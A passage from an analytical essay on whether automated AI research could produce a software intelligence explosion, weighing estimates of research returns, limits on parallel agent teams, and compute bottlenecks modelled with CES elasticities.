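Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant. Their final range is mostly judgement, since they have no measurements to support doubling the estimate for new abilities or reducing it for fixed hardware. The range also runs from below 1, where the loop gives a large one-time gain, to above 1, where it gives accelerating progress.

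### Counting computing as research effort

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that the reduction for fixed hardware should be much larger. They first repeated the paper-counting method for language models and got a central estimate higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning, with a 90% range entirely above 1. But a count of papers leaves out most of what a modern lab spends on research, so they then used a method that counts both researchers and computing at OpenAI.

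The method uses the fact that when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. To combine people and computing into one measure of effort, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of the research budget. The reasoning is that if a lab spends two-thirds of its budget on computing and spends sensibly, 1% more computing should add about two-thirds of 1% to its research effort. The calculation has three steps:

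- OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, and its staff grew about 2.3-fold.
- With computing at 67% of the budget, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year.
- Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r is about 0.96.

This is just below 1, and fixed hardware lowers it further. If the number of automated researchers doubles while computing stays the same, research effort rises by only 26%, because researchers account for only a third of it. The loop then accelerates only if a third of r exceeds 1, so r must be above 3. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below this threshold, including those that came from counting papers. The threshold depends on computing's share of the budget, which they put between 59% and 75%. r would have to exceed about 2.4 at the lower figure and 4 at the higher.

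The same correction removes most of the margin in Aschenbrenner's estimate. He counted a tenfold rise in staff over four years but left out the growth in computing. If hardware grew fourfold a year, the rate given in the post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a lab's computing rose about 250-fold over that time. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, total effort rose almost 90-fold, and his estimate of r falls from 2 to about 1.

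Aschenbrenner replies, as do Eth and Davidson, that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could still run more experiments each month. They are right, but past efficiency gains did the same for human researchers. The measured r already includes this benefit, and adding it again would count it twice. To escape the bottleneck, automated researchers would have to get more from each experiment than human researchers did as their software improved. The main dispute about computing power is how easily thinking can replace experiments. Budget shares can't settle it because they apply only to small changes around a lab's present mix of people and chips.

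Weaknesses in Ho and Whitfill's data may instead make their estimate of r too low. OpenAI draws on outside ideas, such as the residual connection, which came from computer vision and is now standard in language models. Research effort in universities has probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

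Cunningham and colleagues used the same method in September 2026 and estimated r at about 1, with software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripling every year. Their measure of effort leaves out the computing that labs use to run AI research agents, because no lab publishes that figure. The amount was probably small in the years their data cover, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing faster and software efficiency is not, r is now below 1.

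### Biases in the measured rate of software progress

Every estimate of r for AI depends on how fast software has improved, which is still uncertain. Replacing threefold a year with Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold would raise Cunningham and colleagues' r from 1 to about 2.1, still below Ho and Whitfill's threshold of 3. The increase may be smaller, because part of the newer figure comes from training after the initial phase, which has grown only recently and may have taken extra computing to develop.

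Other errors could push the estimate down. Many measurements assume that all labs have equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that if this assumption is wrong, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than a leading estimate.

Algorithms that help more at larger scale may also have inflated the measured rate. In the comparison of the Transformer with an older design, most of the measured gain came from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gain exceeded 20,000-fold at the largest scale, but that figure was extrapolated across five OOMs from small experiments.

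Cunningham and colleagues show how much this could matter with an extreme example. Suppose a better algorithm improves a model only if the lab has enough computing power for training to take advantage of it. Automated researchers could then invent far better algorithms without making the lab's models any better until it had more chips. An equation fitted to the years of rapid growth would not reveal this limit, because algorithms and chips improved together in those years.

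They also offer a more optimistic explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. A lab that could not add chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips it had. Nobody has tested how many such algorithms exist. In 2026, Ho returned to the question for Epoch AI. He thought a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had previously believed, and put the chance of five OOMs in a year at about 15%.

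The equation might also be wrong for this purpose. Jones wrote it for economies whose research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and the forecast applies it to a jump of many orders of magnitude. It has no limit on how much work can happen at the same time, so it implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. It also counts researchers without accounting for how intelligent they are. Infinite copies of GPT-2 would not produce much research, but a few researchers much smarter than any human might produce a lot. The true returns could be higher or lower than any of the estimates, depending on how much intelligence is worth.

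### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical data. They propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how many useful algorithms each group finds. If groups with little computing find almost as many, a fixed stock of chips would matter less than the budget shares suggest. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much of past progress came from better data.

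These experiments are expensive because testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much computing as training a leading model, which only a few companies could do. Varying the number of human researchers as well would disrupt a lab's normal work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human researchers, which would be cheaper and would test the kind of labour the forecast is about.

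Their cheapest proposal is for labs to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and twice both. Ho and Whitfill's weights imply that doubling only the researchers would increase a team's research effort by about 26%, while doubling only the computing would increase it by about 59%.

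## How many researchers can usefully work at once

A robot maker that doubles its factories, workers and materials can build at least twice as many robots, because it can do everything twice. A lab that doubles its researchers may not make twice as many discoveries, because both halves of the lab could discover the same algorithm. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) uses this contrast to argue that the standard models of an intelligence explosion leave out a limit on how many researchers can work at once.

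### Why twice the researchers may not make twice the progress

Copies of one AI model are especially likely to duplicate each other's work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The best agents produced more improvement for the money than people would have, but only up to a budget of about $3,000, because their gains flattened sooner. METR explains that running a second copy of an agent wouldn't double the gain if the agent can find only certain improvements, because the first copy would already have found them.

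Some discoveries also have to come in a particular order. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes 153 speedrun attempts by 18 AI models. The best models kept going back to ideas that had failed. Anthropic's Opus 5 improved its best result by retuning a setting after the rest of its recipe had changed, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 deleted two parts of its previous best recipe once a new method had made them useless. A thousand agents testing ideas in parallel on the original recipe would probably have missed gains like these.

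Someone also has to combine the researchers' results. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used a task adapted from Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a small language model's training code, runs a short training job and keeps any change that helps. Three agents made quick early gains when they worked separately while a coordinator merged their successful changes. When three specialists took turns editing one shared script, the code broke more easily.

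### Fewer researchers who think faster

A lab can reduce duplication by running fewer copies at higher speed. In the trade described earlier, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. Suppose progress rises in proportion to each researcher's speed, but only as the number of researchers to the power λ. The trade then speeds up research whenever λ is below two-thirds, even though total thinking falls. With a λ of 0.4, research would go 3.6 times as fast after the trade, while with a λ of 0.7 it would go 15% slower.

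However, running AI researchers faster shortens only their thinking time. A researcher who spends half the day waiting for experiments gets less than twice as much done by thinking 25 times as fast, unless other work fills the wait. Extra copies don't shorten the wait either, because much of the computation in a training run depends on the results of earlier computation. A decade of progress can therefore happen in a year only if the longest series of steps that must be done one after another takes no more than a year.

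### Trammell's ceiling

Jones's equation allows for duplicated work but sets no limit on how much work can happen at once, which Trammell finds implausible. A robot factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers join it, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell argues that a lab could not get enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each of the 10 trillion adjustable numbers in a large model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With today's storage, a device holding all of them would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

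He therefore adds a quantity that he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and recombining the results. Effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. If a lab had 100 million automated researchers but could coordinate only 1 million, the other 99 million would add nothing until its methods improved. Better technology raises this ceiling, so it can rise while an intelligence explosion is under way. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

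- **Full explosion:** the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, and the standard models hold.
- **Slower explosion:** the ceiling rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- **Faster growth without endless acceleration:** the ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep climbing.

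Adding a ceiling on useful researchers to the equation shows how fast that ceiling would have to rise. The table uses λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives r = 2, Aschenbrenner's estimate. It also assumes that, from the first day, the lab has more researchers than it can use.

| Case | Rise in usable researchers with each doubling of software efficiency | Pace of progress once software is 100 times as efficient |
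|---|---|---|
| Full explosion | 100% | 3.2 times the first day's |
| Slower explosion | 68% | 1.8 times the first day's |
| Faster growth without endless acceleration | 41% | same as the first day's |

With an r of 2, progress accelerates in the standard models, but it would slow down if the number of usable researchers rose by less than 41% with each doubling.

Past growth rates can't show which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so past growth reflects conditions below the ceiling and gives little information about where the ceiling is. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion with fixed chips, but an r above 1 is compatible with all three cases. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he objects to treating the usual evidence as sufficient,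 especially for forecasting when the explosion would come.

### What could raise the ceiling

Trammell accepts that automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies can share context, code and experiment logs. He expects a large one-time jump in the number that can work together. But if the number of researchers keeps growing fast enough, it eventually reaches that higher limit too.

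AI systems could also improve their own coordination, and engineers are already reducing the share of tokens it uses. In *SwarmResearch*, a system for automated research, the coordinating agent used 8% to 11% of all tokens. In a newer design described in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), it used less than 1%. In Trammell's model, though, finding better ways to coordinate is itself research, subject to the same limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

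Two further replies don't depend on coordination. Faster chips and algorithms would speed up the steps that have to happen in order. Each system could also get better at choosing the right experiment, so a lab would need fewer attempts in parallel. Better judgement is probably the strongest reply, since it would speed up research even if the number of useful researchers never rose.

However, it is a disadvantage for all the copies to share the same judgement. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging any number of equally good forecasters is at most as accurate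 as averaging 1.3 independent ones. With the typical human correlations, the limit is between 3 and 10.

These models came from three different companies. Copies of one model would presumably have even more in common, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer. It also finds that errors are more correlated between more accurate models, so better judgement may not bring more variety.

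Researchers have an advantage over forecasters because experiments can expose mistaken beliefs. Shared blind spots do the most harm before the experiments, when researchers choose what to test. In Prime Intellect's speedrun attempts, "almost every model finds the same winning ideas", and none found a fundamentally new method. But after 24 hours, two attempts by the same model typically ended about 54 training steps apart, compared with a gap of 690 steps between the starting recipe and the human record. A lab can therefore gain something by running several copies and keeping the best result.

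Trammell thinks developers could eventually make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human one by fine-tuning copies and letting them learn different things. A simpler method is to mix models. In the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), a system that combined several leading models did better on the autoresearch task than any of them alone when each ran 123 experiments. The gains were modest, and because the comparison was with single models, they may have come partly from teamwork rather than from the variety of models.

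### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers have begun to vary the number of AI agents on a fixed task, and the results depend heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that exchanges grew as the number of agents to the power 1.724, so ten times as many agents would need about 53 times as many exchanges. With a fixed token budget, each agent had too few tokens left for reasoning when there were more than three or four agents. But the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, less than an hour of human thought by Aschenbrenner's measure, so the finding may not carry over to agents that use millions.

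Dividing work among several agents can also make the results worse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites a planning task whose steps had to be done in strict order, on which every multi-agent arrangement scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

The largest teams have done better at building software. Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave up to 1,024 agents six hours to recreate existing programs from scratch (*Agensh*, 2026). The agents had no manager, so they claimed their own tasks, posted findings and merged one another's code. On five difficult programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19% with one agent to 21% with 8, 27% with 32 and 29% with 128. On the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 34% with one agent to 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024.

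Larger teams also reached the same score sooner. On pandoc, 8 agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check, while 128 agents had done so by the 30-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.4. This estimate is very rough because the checks were half an hour apart.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower ceiling. It tested a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and tuning machine-learning methods. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. The agents shared a forum and had no assigned roles. On all four tasks tested with very large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

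The forum records suggest this is because agents quickly copied a teammate's best solution, which helped a small team but could pull a large one toward a single approach. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best answer within ten minutes. Teams with an appointed manager did worse on the three tasks used to compare the two arrangements, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

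Wang and colleagues' results probably differ from Zhan and colleagues' because the tasks were different. A program has thousands of parts, and each agent can add one. On Wang and colleagues' tasks only the best solution counted, so the hundredth agent helped only if it found something better than the other 99 had. AI research includes both kinds of work, but searching for a better algorithm is more like Wang and colleagues' tasks. Their evidence on large teams is limited, though, with only one to five runs at each size, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only new and unread posts.

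Teams can also use extra agents to finish sooner. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents. When one agent could use as many tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four-fifths of the organisation's advantage, but the organisation reached similar scores in an estimated one-third of the time. Zarov and colleagues also mention that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. Thousands of agents can evidently work on one problem together, but without a comparison we can't tell how many the proof needed.

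Experiments on AI research itself have been much smaller. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, but no better on a version of autoresearch. Shen and colleagues used at most three workers, which took turns on a single chip. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs in the cloud, reported that an agent with 16 chips reached the same result nine times faster than a simulated search that ran one experiment at a time. That test varied the number of simultaneous experiments but used only one researcher.

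None of these experiments measures the ceiling that Trammell describes. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. Fixing the period would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the tendency of improvements to get harder to find over time. Researchers could see at what size the extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size changes.

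The test would be expensive. METR's speedrun attempts cost around $10,000 each, and experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most of them. At that price, a single trial with 1,000 agents would cost about $10 million. Each added agent would need its own computing power for experiments, because if the agents shared a fixed number of chips, the results would reflect a shortage of compute as well as the limits of teamwork.

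## Limited computing power for experiments

Aschenbrenner calls the fixed supply of chips for experiments probably the most important bottleneck, and pictures the automated researchers "sitting around waiting for their jobs to finish". AI research is largely trial and error because researchers often can't tell in advance whether a change to a training method will help, so they have to train models and measure the results.

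By his own figures, each automated researcher would have little computing power for experiments. If half of a fleet of 30 million A100-equivalents went to experiments, 100 million automated researchers would have 0.15 chips each, or about three and a half hours a day on one chip. A few hundred people sharing the same 15 million chips would have tens of thousands each. He expects the lab's training cluster to be able to train 100,000 GPT-4-level models in a year, or one for every thousand automated researchers.

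Tom Davidson sets out the case for this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though he doubts it. The sceptics argue that researchers could use their chips better for a while by planning experiments more carefully. Progress would then slow, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last and the number of chips stays the same.

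### Academics and companies with few chips

Aschenbrenner thinks the most compelling version of the objection comes from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs make most of the progress on leading models. If extra researchers sped up progress as much as the forecast assumes, the academics should contribute more than they do. Bradbury attributes their small contribution to a lack of computing power.

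In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner answers that only a few thousand academics are comparable to lab staff, and that until recently most of them didn't work on language models at all. Those who do lack the labs' knowledge of training large models. They often compare a new method with a badly tuned older one, so nobody can tell whether it is an improvement. Academics also can't work at 10 or 100 times human speed or make copies of themselves.

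What the labs know partly supports Bradbury's argument, because they learned much of it from experiments that no university could afford. Automated researchers would start with that knowledge, far ahead of any academic, but they would need more experiments to add to it.

As a counterexample, Aschenbrenner also points to Google DeepMind, which was rumoured to have far more computing for experiments than OpenAI but didn't seem to be improving its algorithms much faster. Later estimates show no such gap in total computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind at about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and OpenAI at 1.7 million. The two may have differed more in 2024, but the rumour is weak evidence.

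Companies with few chips are a better test than universities of how much limited computing power slows research, because they work on the same problems as the leading labs. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is more than ten times what two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, together spent over roughly the same period. Yet DeepSeek, another Chinese company, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Epoch AI cites this as an example of a company making up for scarce chips by using them more efficiently.

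These companies were following others, though. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to train on. A company that learns from the leaders' results can skip many of the experiments behind them, but a lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have no leaders to learn from.

### The case for a tenfold gain

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up depends on the automated researchers getting ten times as much out of each chip. Some of his reasons for expecting this are much better supported by evidence than others.

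Researchers usually test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to larger ones. Training the original Transformer took a few days on eight chips. Automated researchers could concentrate on the biggest gains and skip much of the compute-intensive checking that labs do before a major training run. They could also look for ways to improve finished models without a large training run.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how well small experiments work. They trained language models with up to 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and removed past improvements to see how much each had helped. Changes made to the Transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size they tried, so a lab could have measured those gains with little computing power. But the gains that didn't depend on scale totaled less than tenfold.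 The separate gains also didn't simply multiply when improvements were combined. In one combination they implied a 22-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was eightfold.

The largest gains grew with scale, and small tests understated them. Small tests also misled the field in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data, and recommended too little data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the study. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction found that the correction, the Chinchilla scaling laws, made training 3.7 times more efficient. Aschenbrenner himself lists it among the simple breakthroughs that he thinks show AI research is easy to automate.

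Still, a small test is useful if it identifies the better method, even if it measures the gain inaccurately. The Transformer beat the older design even in small runs. A lab that relied on small tests would miss only the methods that need a large training run to show an advantage, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

Automated researchers could save computing by making fewer mistakes. A thousand of them could spend the equivalent of a month checking the code before an experiment starts. Aschenbrenner's colleagues at AI labs agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that research keeps chips less busy than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between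 runs. This confirms that labs waste some computing, but no lab has published how much.

Better judgement could reduce the number of experiments automated researchers need to run. An intern at a leading lab told Aschenbrenner that a senior researcher kept rejecting proposed experiments because the results were already predictable. Automated researchers could develop this judgement by training on the outcomes of millions of experiments, and might learn to predict a large run's result from its first 1%.

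There is some early evidence that AI could reduce the number of experiments a lab needs by making better research decisions than people. Favaro and Clark at Anthropic compared decisions made by people and by Claude in AI research. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025, as Cunningham and colleagues report. This comparison of single decisions doesn't establish how many experiments a lab would save. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one. Their median answer was six times.

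**More efficient experiments.** Aschenbrenner expects better algorithms to free chips for more experiments, and points out that the cost of reaching a given score in mathematics fell almost 1,000-fold in two years. He also thinks better methods for spreading training across many sites could let the lab run experiments on its inference chips, adding perhaps ten times more computing. Of his reasons, the fall in cost has the best evidence, but as noted earlier, the historical trend already includes the benefit of more efficient experiments.

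If avoiding mistakes and choosing better experiments each cut the computing power needed by a factor of three, together they would almost give the tenfold gain. But a lab can make these savings only once, while the forecast depends on the higher speed lasting through five orders of magnitude of increasingly difficult improvements.

### How labs divide their computing

OpenAI was not unusual in spending only about a tenth of its R&D compute budget on final training runs. Two Chinese companies went public in January 2026 and disclosed their spending, which Denain and Wu compared with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models.

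| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The figure for MiniMax depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without MiniMax's video models, the share is about 12%. Not all of the remaining spending is for experiments.

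These shares support both sides of the argument. Companies of very different sizes spend several times as much on exploration as on final training, which they presumably wouldn't do if a little testing were enough. But this also means that a lab has a large pool of computing in which to look for savings.

Labs could also move chips between research and serving customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing about equally between R&D and inference in 2025. Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference that year and $4.1 billion on R&D.

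Labs have begun to divide their research compute between experiments and AI researchers. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to its own coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so it must have been 1% or less at the start. OpenAI hasn't published the current share.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function. For AI research it gives the speed of software progress:

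speed = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour. Both start at 1, which gives a speed of 1. α (alpha) is the weight on computing power. ρ (rho) sets how easily labour can replace computing power, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ).

If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, labour and chips are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips limits the lab's speed however many researchers it adds. At exactly 1 there is no limit, but if labour and chips have equal weights, the lab needs four times the labour to double its speed.

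Suppose ρ is −0.4, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.71, and the weights are equal. With a thousand times more labour, L^ρ falls to 0.063 and the speed is (0.5 + 0.032)^(−2.5), or 4.9. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the speed approaches its ceiling of 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7. A ceiling of ten requires an elasticity of about 0.77.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited labour |
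|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.77 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The first tenfold increase in labour has a similar effect in every row except the top one, so a lab could learn little about the ceiling from a modest increase in its workforce.

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to computing. At an elasticity of 0.71, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 if computing has a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget, and rises to almost 16 if the weight is one-third. With the two-thirds weight, a tenfold gain needs an elasticity of about 0.85.

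But these ceilings assume a fixed amount of computing for experiments, and a lab can reassign chips. Aschenbrenner's forecast gives half the chips to a workforce a million times larger. At an elasticity of 0.71, almost all of those researchers would add nothing. The lab would do better to keep 1% of them and use the other 99% of the researchers' chips for experiments, which would nearly double the computing for experiments. With equal weights, research would then go about ten times as fast, instead of 5.6 times. The forecast already assumes that the lab stops using those chips to serve customers.

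### The analogy with factories

In a passage quoted by Forethought, Epoch AI argued that a software intelligence explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". It based this on a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

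Davidson couldn't tell where "less than an order of magnitude" came from, but the CES function can produce it. As labour becomes more plentiful, each further increase adds less. As in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the feedback loop accelerates only while r multiplied by labour's share of research effort is above 1. With equal weights, labour's share starts at a half. Once software is 5.7 times as efficient and the lab has 5.7 times as many researchers, the share has fallen to a third, so acceleration stops if r is 3.

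In Aschenbrenner's scenario, labour increases a million-fold almost at once, and its share falls immediately to 0.4%. Research at first runs 5.6 times as fast as before, then slows as ideas get harder to find. With an r of 2, a λ of 1 and his starting pace of half an order of magnitude a year, software would become about 18 times as efficient in the first year, compared with the 100,000 times he forecasts.

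Davidson replies that evidence from factories is of little use for predicting AI research. Economists estimate these elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but the forecast involves a change of many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And AI researchers can test ideas on small models, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

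Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around a new mix of inputs. Fast automated researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks. In principle they could replace chips altogether by working through a neural network's calculations in their heads. Davidson credits this idea to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and accepts that it would never be practical.

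He gives more weight to two other arguments. First, AI can improve in several ways, such as through smaller experiments, better-designed ones, better tools around a model, or better data, and a lab needs only one that doesn't require many chips. Second, the ceilings seem too low to him. After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

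The argument about ceilings probably influences that range the most, but it is also the least independent, because the two sides disagree about the ceiling itself and Davidson chooses the elasticity to fit his view of it. He tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver at least five OOMs in under a year despite the shortage of computing power. Ho's later estimate of 15% is within Davidson's range.

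### Testing the formula against history

Greenblatt argues that the history of AI is evidence against a low elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. He estimates that the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while human labour at the frontier has grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, extra computing power should be almost worthless by now.

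Assume that labs spend their money sensibly, that the elasticity is 0.71, and that computing and labour each took half of the budget in 2012. If computing has since grown 10,000 times more than labour, then under the formula it should now take about 2.5% of the budget, but at OpenAI it takes around two-thirds.

Greenblatt also asks us to imagine a company with a leading lab's chips and only one researcher, who thinks at a tenth of normal speed. Applied to that company, the formula would imply that unlimited superintelligent staff could speed it up less than sixfold. Real labs would already be far more than six times as fast as this company. He sees no reason for the gains to stop at the level of today's staff, unless that happens to be about the most that today's chips can support.

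Davidson accepts that the history makes a low elasticity between labour and total computing less likely. He thinks the imaginary company is a weaker example, because the calculation assumes that neither input is yet a severe bottleneck, and the company's one researcher couldn't use the chips the company already had. Today's labs pay very high salaries for top researchers, who also ask for more chips, so both inputs still seem valuable.

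The historical argument is also weaker if research depends on the number of experiments near the size of a leading training run. Leading runs use far more computing power than they did in 2012, so the number of these experiments researchers can run may hardly have grown.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity from AI companies' data. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing used for research.

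When researchers become more expensive relative to computing, a lab should use more computing per researcher, and the elasticity measures how much more. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and the lab uses 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

Using total research computing, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments near the scale of a leading model, they estimated −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

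The answers differ because computing became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Over the period, labs spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If the price of computing is measured per chip, labs shifted their spending toward it as it got cheaper, which suggests that it can replace other inputs. If the price is measured per large experiment, they did so even as it got more expensive, which suggests that other inputs can't replace it.

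Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate based on those experiments could therefore be badly wrong.

The dependent variable in the regression for large experiments is research computing per employee, and training compute is a control. But research computing is training compute divided by three, so the control is also part of the dependent variable. The estimated elasticity therefore comes entirely from how staff numbers moved with relative wages, and the data contain no separate information about how much computing went to research.

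Denain and Wu's later figures show that the one-third ratio is rough. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D computing as on final training runs in 2024, MiniMax about three times and Z.ai about seven times. The regressions allow each company its own baseline, so differences between companies wouldn't bias the results, but a change in the ratio over time would. Denain and Wu have only one period for each company, so their figures can't show whether the ratio changed.

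The finding that chips and researchers are substitutes is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but only an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on the gains from adding researchers alone. At 0.89, with equal weights on chips and researchers, the ceiling would be about 330-fold, far above the forecast tenfold gain.

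One reason to prefer large experiments as the measure is that adding training compute to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if total computing were the right input. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether research needs more computing for experiments as training runs grow. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote in a July research note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any single bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

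### When better software makes experiments cheaper

The CES function describes research at one moment, so a low elasticity doesn't settle what happens as software improves. A model with constant chips can include that change by letting better software raise both inputs:

growth rate of A = θ × (A^κ × K)^a × (A^δ × L)^b × A^(−β)

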